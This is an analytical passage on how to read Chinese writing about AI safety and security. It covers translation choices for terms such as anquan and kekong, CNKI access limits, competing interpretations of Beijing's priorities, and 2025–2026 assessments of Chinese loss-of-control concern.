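Newsletters cover more texts in less depth. Concordia AI summarises Chinese work on AI safety, while ChinAI, edited by Jeff Ding, lets its readers vote on what to translate. In the ChinAI issue *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding says readers voted overwhelmingly for a CAICT report. In *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he highlights a harmless-looking prompt that trapped DeepSeek's R1 model in endless reasoning. He also says he had read only half of the 40-page report he was discussing.

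These choices are reasonable, but they leave different impressions, both misleading. Loss of control appears in Chinese security writing but is not its main subject. CSIS published Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong's article together with a CAICT paper on AI-generated content, remarks by a vice minister of science and the readout of a government meeting on the rural economy. Someone who read only those four texts would think that Chinese experts care about growth, public opinion and the United States, and hardly at all about machines that escape control. Concordia AI's readers could easily conclude the opposite, because Concordia AI looks for extreme risks when it compiles its newsletter. When it covered four expert commentaries on TC260's first framework, it stressed how prominent those risks were in them.

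The same speech can look different in two editions. CSET's introduction to its translation of the Xinhua report on the Politburo's April 2025 session says that Xi stressed superiority in AI and better Chinese chips. The "key takeaways" in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) cover tax policy, education, regulation and foreign cooperation, but not chips. CSET translates Xi's aim as to "win superiority", and CSIS as to "gain an advantage". Translations of the official goal of becoming a *wangluo qiangguo*, literally a "network strong nation", also differ. DigiChina's *Understanding the role and meaning of wǎngluò qiángguó* uses "cyber superpower", while CSET prefers "cyber powerhouse".

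Official English versions are no substitute for the Chinese originals. When the Politburo first studied AI in 2018, Chinese state media gave considerably less detail in English than in Chinese, according to DigiChina.

### What the databases leave out

Foreign scholars who read Chinese depend heavily on the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a commercial database estimated to hold at least 90% of the country's scholarly publications. On 1 April 2023, CNKI cut foreign universities off from part of its collection. *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (Times Higher Education, 2023) attributes this to an apparent directive from the security services, while *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (Society for Chinese Studies Librarians, 2023) attributes it to new oversight requirements from the internet regulator.

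The loss of access was smaller than the headlines suggested. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* notes that only four databases closed, covering theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the census, while the much larger journal database stayed open. Stanford Libraries' *Chinese electronic resources* lists all four as restored for Stanford's users, with the theses returning in April 2024.

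Most of the Chinese literature on AI and national security appears in journals, which foreign readers could still get after CNKI restricted their access. They would have missed conference papers and dissertations, including any by Party School students, just as Chinese scholars were starting to write about ChatGPT. CNKI never carried the internal reports that CICIR and other institutes write for the leadership.

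### Anquan and "controllable"

Readers have to work out which sense of *anquan* an author means, accidental harm or hostile attack. Some translators, including Ding and Sheehan, avoid the choice by writing "safety/security". A single document can involve several senses. The draft standard for generative AI, for example, is mainly about objectionable content, but according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot* it also covers cybersecurity and has a clause on the supply chain of the hardware and software underlying a model.

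Some Chinese engineers also find the word *anquan* a problem. In *Not All anquan Is the Same*, Xingyu Zhao (2026), of Wuhan University's cyber security school, proposes that researchers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保), a word for the protection of people and buildings, for security. Zhao distinguishes the two roughly as Fang Binxing does, with safety concerning harm a system causes and security concerning threats to the system.

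Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker could still bypass the check on software updates and change how the car's sensors judge an obstacle. If the review papers call everything an *anquan* problem, a reviewer may ask for a better hazard analysis without asking who can install an update. Zhao would leave the names of existing laws and standards alone, so official texts would stay ambiguous even if engineers adopted the proposed terms. The proposal also has no separate word for the security of the Party, the sense that matters most to many security scholars.

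"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) can refer to human control of a system or to national control of it. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) defines the term, as Chinese technology policy uses it, as describing systems that behave as expected and are free of outside interference. This definition covers both meanings, since the first condition implies human control and the second implies national control.

The same entry describes the central bank's promise of "controllable anonymity" for its digital currency. A user can make payments of up to 2,000 yuan with only a phone number, but if the bank suspects fraud, it can pass the case to the police, who can identify the phone's owner. Here the state controls how its citizens use a technology that works as intended.

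National control is the older concern in technology policy. According to Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021), Xi wanted China to adopt foreign technology only if it was "controllable". In 2019 regulators put "secure and controllable" in draft rules on cybersecurity reviews, but replaced it in the final version with the much clearer "supply chain security".

English versions can hide whether a Chinese text is about technological self-reliance or machines that act on their own. Xi uses *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) to describe chips and basic software free of troublesome foreign dependence. CSET translates it as "autonomously controllable", and CSIS writes of an "autonomous, controllable, and coordinated" system of software and hardware. An English reader could easily take either phrase to mean software that runs itself.

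### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

Chinese leaders have used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) about AI since at least 2018, and each of its three words can be read in two ways.

| Word | If humans command the system | If the nation commands the technology |
|---|---|---|
| *Anquan* | It does not hurt people by accident | Hostile states cannot sabotage it or steal from it |
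| Reliable | It works the same way each time | It stays available if a foreign supplier stops deliveries |
| Controllable | Its operators can correct or stop it | China can run and change it without foreign permission |

In 2018 Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent the risks of AI, to protect the people's interests and national security, and to ensure that AI was *anquan* (safe or secure), reliable and controllable. The mention of risk prevention suggests human control of AI. The mention of national security, and Xi's demand earlier in the speech that China hold core AI technologies in its own hands, suggest Chinese control of the technology. DigiChina's translators rendered *anquan* as "secure", and Sheehan thinks that for years the context pointed to sovereign control rather than technical safety.

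The 2025 speech is easier to interpret. The phrase comes at the end of a sentence about laws, ethical rules, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and ethical rules wouldn't help a government cope with a ban on chip sales. Xi had also used *zizhu kekong* for chips earlier in the speech, so he already had a term for the sovereign meaning. CSET's "safety" therefore fits better than "secure."

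This still doesn't show that Xi had runaway AI in mind, since an emergency system could equally deal with deepfakes or a data leak. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* says the phrase was not new, but describes the session as a sign of stronger interest in safety among top leaders.

Context makes the phrase's meaning clearest when an author says what might go wrong and who should act. An author who goes on to require an emergency stop for factory robots means human command, while one who next tells ministries to buy Chinese chips means national command. If neither follows, the phrase may be only a formula that the author was expected to include.

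### Required phrases and private opinions

The phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" is weak evidence that a Chinese text on AI discusses loss of control. According to Concordia AI's summary, a 2024 essay by the head of the office of CICIR's centre on the holistic concept describes AI as the newest and most prominent domain of national security and rejects the idea of developing first and governing later. It recommends work on making models easier to interpret and on keeping AI out of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The essay repeats the phrase but doesn't explicitly discuss loss of control, so a keyword search for "controllable" would wrongly count it as doing so.

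Chinese policy advisers also often say that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Sheehan calls this a long-standing Party phrase, so a scholar who uses it may not have compared that danger with others.

Politics also limits what authors can say. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter article, points out that experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote. They have more freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view, which was true of advanced AI for several years. The article casts doubt on the idea that Chinese scientists' warnings are a show for foreigners, because many come from speeches that were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad.

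Even the term "loss of control" needs checking, because writers use it in different senses. Logogram reports that Zhang Bo, one of the founders of Chinese AI research, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary. Zhang was talking about the unpredictability of neural networks, and named deepfake fraud as a present danger. His usage fits the broad definition that Li Qiang later wrote for CISS, but not the fear that a machine will resist being switched off.

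Scholars may also change their views after publishing a warning. Gao Wen co-wrote the 2021 paper on AI that escapes human control, but Sheehan reports that by July 2024 Gao was describing general AI as a distant possibility.

Chinese academics have some influence on policy. Sheehan says they have a stronger voice in their country's policy debates than American academics have in theirs, partly because they fill the government's advisory bodies. For example, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan 2018) is a lecture that a computer scientist gave to the legislature's standing committee. It shows what the legislators heard, but not whether they accepted it.

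### Three interpretations

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) argues that worry about frontier AI had spread from scientists to officials. He begins with scientists such as Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In October 2023 Yao and Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, co-wrote a paper with foreign colleagues warning of human extinction and asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. That month Xi issued a Global AI Governance Initiative that repeated the 2021 norms' requirement that AI always stay under human control.

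Sheehan's strongest evidence is the Third Plenum's call in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The Party dealt with AI-generated content in a separate passage, so he is confident that the clause is not about censorship. But the official texts that followed were inconsistent. An explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in People's Daily asked for research on "frontier safety technology" for large models. Sheehan also acknowledges that China may have signed the Bletchley Declaration mainly to keep its place in international discussions of AI.

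Other analysts think regime security matters most. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University wrote in 2024 that China's first priority in AI is managing risk, particularly where undesirable content threatens the regime. Yaqiu Wang argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) that the Party's information control is built into Chinese models and can spread abroad with them.

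A third group emphasises competition. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, published an argument that Beijing is pursuing artificial general intelligence as a "sovereign capability", not only practical applications. On this view, spreading AI through the economy brings the Party legitimacy and money, while frontier research makes China self-reliant.

These interpretations conflict less than they seem to. Sheehan and Singer wrote in 2025 that the control of political content had driven China's binding AI rules so far and would probably continue to, but that attention to extreme risks was rising. They also observed that an AI outside human control would be outside the Party's control. A government obsessed with staying in power therefore has its own reason to fear such a system. The main disagreement is about what Beijing would give up to prevent it, which can't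 be determined from speeches.

### What Arcesati and Creemers took from Huang and Yao

CSIS asked two specialists to comment on its four translations, and both focused on rivalry between states in discussing Huang and Yao (Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*). Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, highlights their claim that the United States uses its lead in AI to maintain its hegemony. She contrasts Xi's hope that China can overtake its rivals with their prediction of a world divided into AI "haves and have-nots", and says such pessimism has become more common since Washington restricted chip sales.

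Arcesati found Huang and Yao's advice on cooperating with developing countries the most revealing part. She expected China to put considerable effort into shaping the use of large models there. Her prediction has held up well, since China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. However, others in China wanted the same thing, and nothing shows that officials got the idea from Huang and Yao.

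Creemers saw the article as typical of experts close to the state, who describe a technology, weigh its benefits and risks, and then advise officials. He stressed Huang and Yao's fear that ChatGPT could sway public opinion, which the leadership has worried about since at least 1989. He and Arcesati were right to leave out loss of control, because the article doesn't discuss it. Treating that omission as typical of Chinese experts would be a mistake. CSIS lists Huang as a journalism professor and Yao as a master's student, so neither was well placed to speak for the government.

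### "Is China Serious About AI Safety?"

In their 2025 AI Frontiers essay *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest judged China largely by what its institutions do. The essay is about the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutes launched in Paris that February as a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

The essay includes encouraging evidence. The association's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of the association, used software from Britain's institute to test models for dangers such as strategic deception. Chinese and Western tests were also becoming more alike.

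The association had no staff or budget, and no website in Chinese. DeepSeek signed the safety commitments that Chinese companies made in December 2024, but was not among those that renewed them in July 2025. None of the Chinese companies that signed international commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, although foreign companies' record was patchy too. Singer, Elmgren and Guest concluded that the association, like China's AI safety community in general, had taken little substantive action on global risks.

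*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to give background on the China AI Safety and Development Association. It argues that Beijing backed the association mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. The association's name supports this view, since the English version puts safety before development, while the Chinese version puts development first.

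### Newer assessments, 2026

Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 gave analysts much better evidence. In DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Arcesati says Xi used the term "loss of control" (*shikong*), the first time he is known to have done so about AI specifically. Xi also distinguished endogenous from derivative risks, which suggests some concern about faults in the models themselves.

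Arcesati is not sure that Chinese leaders worry about misaligned AI in the way foreign safety researchers do. She reads an essay in the Party's main theory journal as giving human control a wider meaning that includes people keeping their own judgement and power. In that sense, humans could lose control by letting machines decide too much, even if no machine disobeyed.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noticed that Xi gave these risks a prominent place, whereas leaders used to mention safety briefly at the end. Lu thinks extreme risks seemed remote to Beijing while Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are close to the frontier, Lu argues, China needs to show that it shares other countries' concerns, especially in markets where it hopes to sell its models. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

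Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects stricter testing before companies release models, and tighter limits on what they can release. If she is right, that would help answer Lu's question, because a leadership that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to delay its own companies' products.

### Checking a text

An author's post shows how much access they have to officials, and sometimes what they have to gain. A warning from Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo, is better evidence of what leaders hear than one from a master's student. Zhang Bo is chief scientist at a company that sells AI security, which gives him an incentive to emphasise the dangers, though he may well be right about them.

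Outsiders can use a paper's outlet and publication date to help interpret it. An essay in the Party's theory journal has passed a political test that an article in an engineering journal hasn't. Arcesati used one such essay to interpret Xi because it appeared the day before his speech.

Texts written for foreigners may serve diplomacy, and official messages can differ between home and abroad. Brookings found that Beijing dismissed foreign security fears about Huawei as "lame excuses" while voicing similar fears at home about foreign equipment. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of TC260's framework was mainly for Chinese regulators and developers, which makes it better evidence of what Chinese experts think. Its official English translation suggests foreign readers, but TC260 released the text during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the week after,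 and the first version had already led to Chinese standards.

When a document names a risk but no remedy, the risk may be there only to make the list complete. TC260's second framework added a remedy for AI that escapes control, calling for circuit breakers, "one-click control" and human authority over final decisions, so its drafters had at least considered how to respond. Its remedy for flaws in open-source models is much thinner and amounts to stronger assessment. A remedy can also fit more than one risk. If Beijing restricted foreign access to Chinese models, as media reports suggested in July 2026, it might be worried about dangerous AI or about losing technology to competitors.

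The last check is whether later official texts repeat the idea. The demand that AI stay under human control meets this check. Xi adopted it in his initiative, and it later appeared as "Control Remains with Humans", one of nine ethical principles in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026). Repetition alone can turn an idea into another formula, so it matters more when later texts add a deadline, a responsible body or a test. In January 2025 TC260 listed a planned guide to building guardrails against loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it. Publishing that guide, or requiring companies to pass a loss-of-control test before releasing a model, would be better evidence of official concern than another speech.
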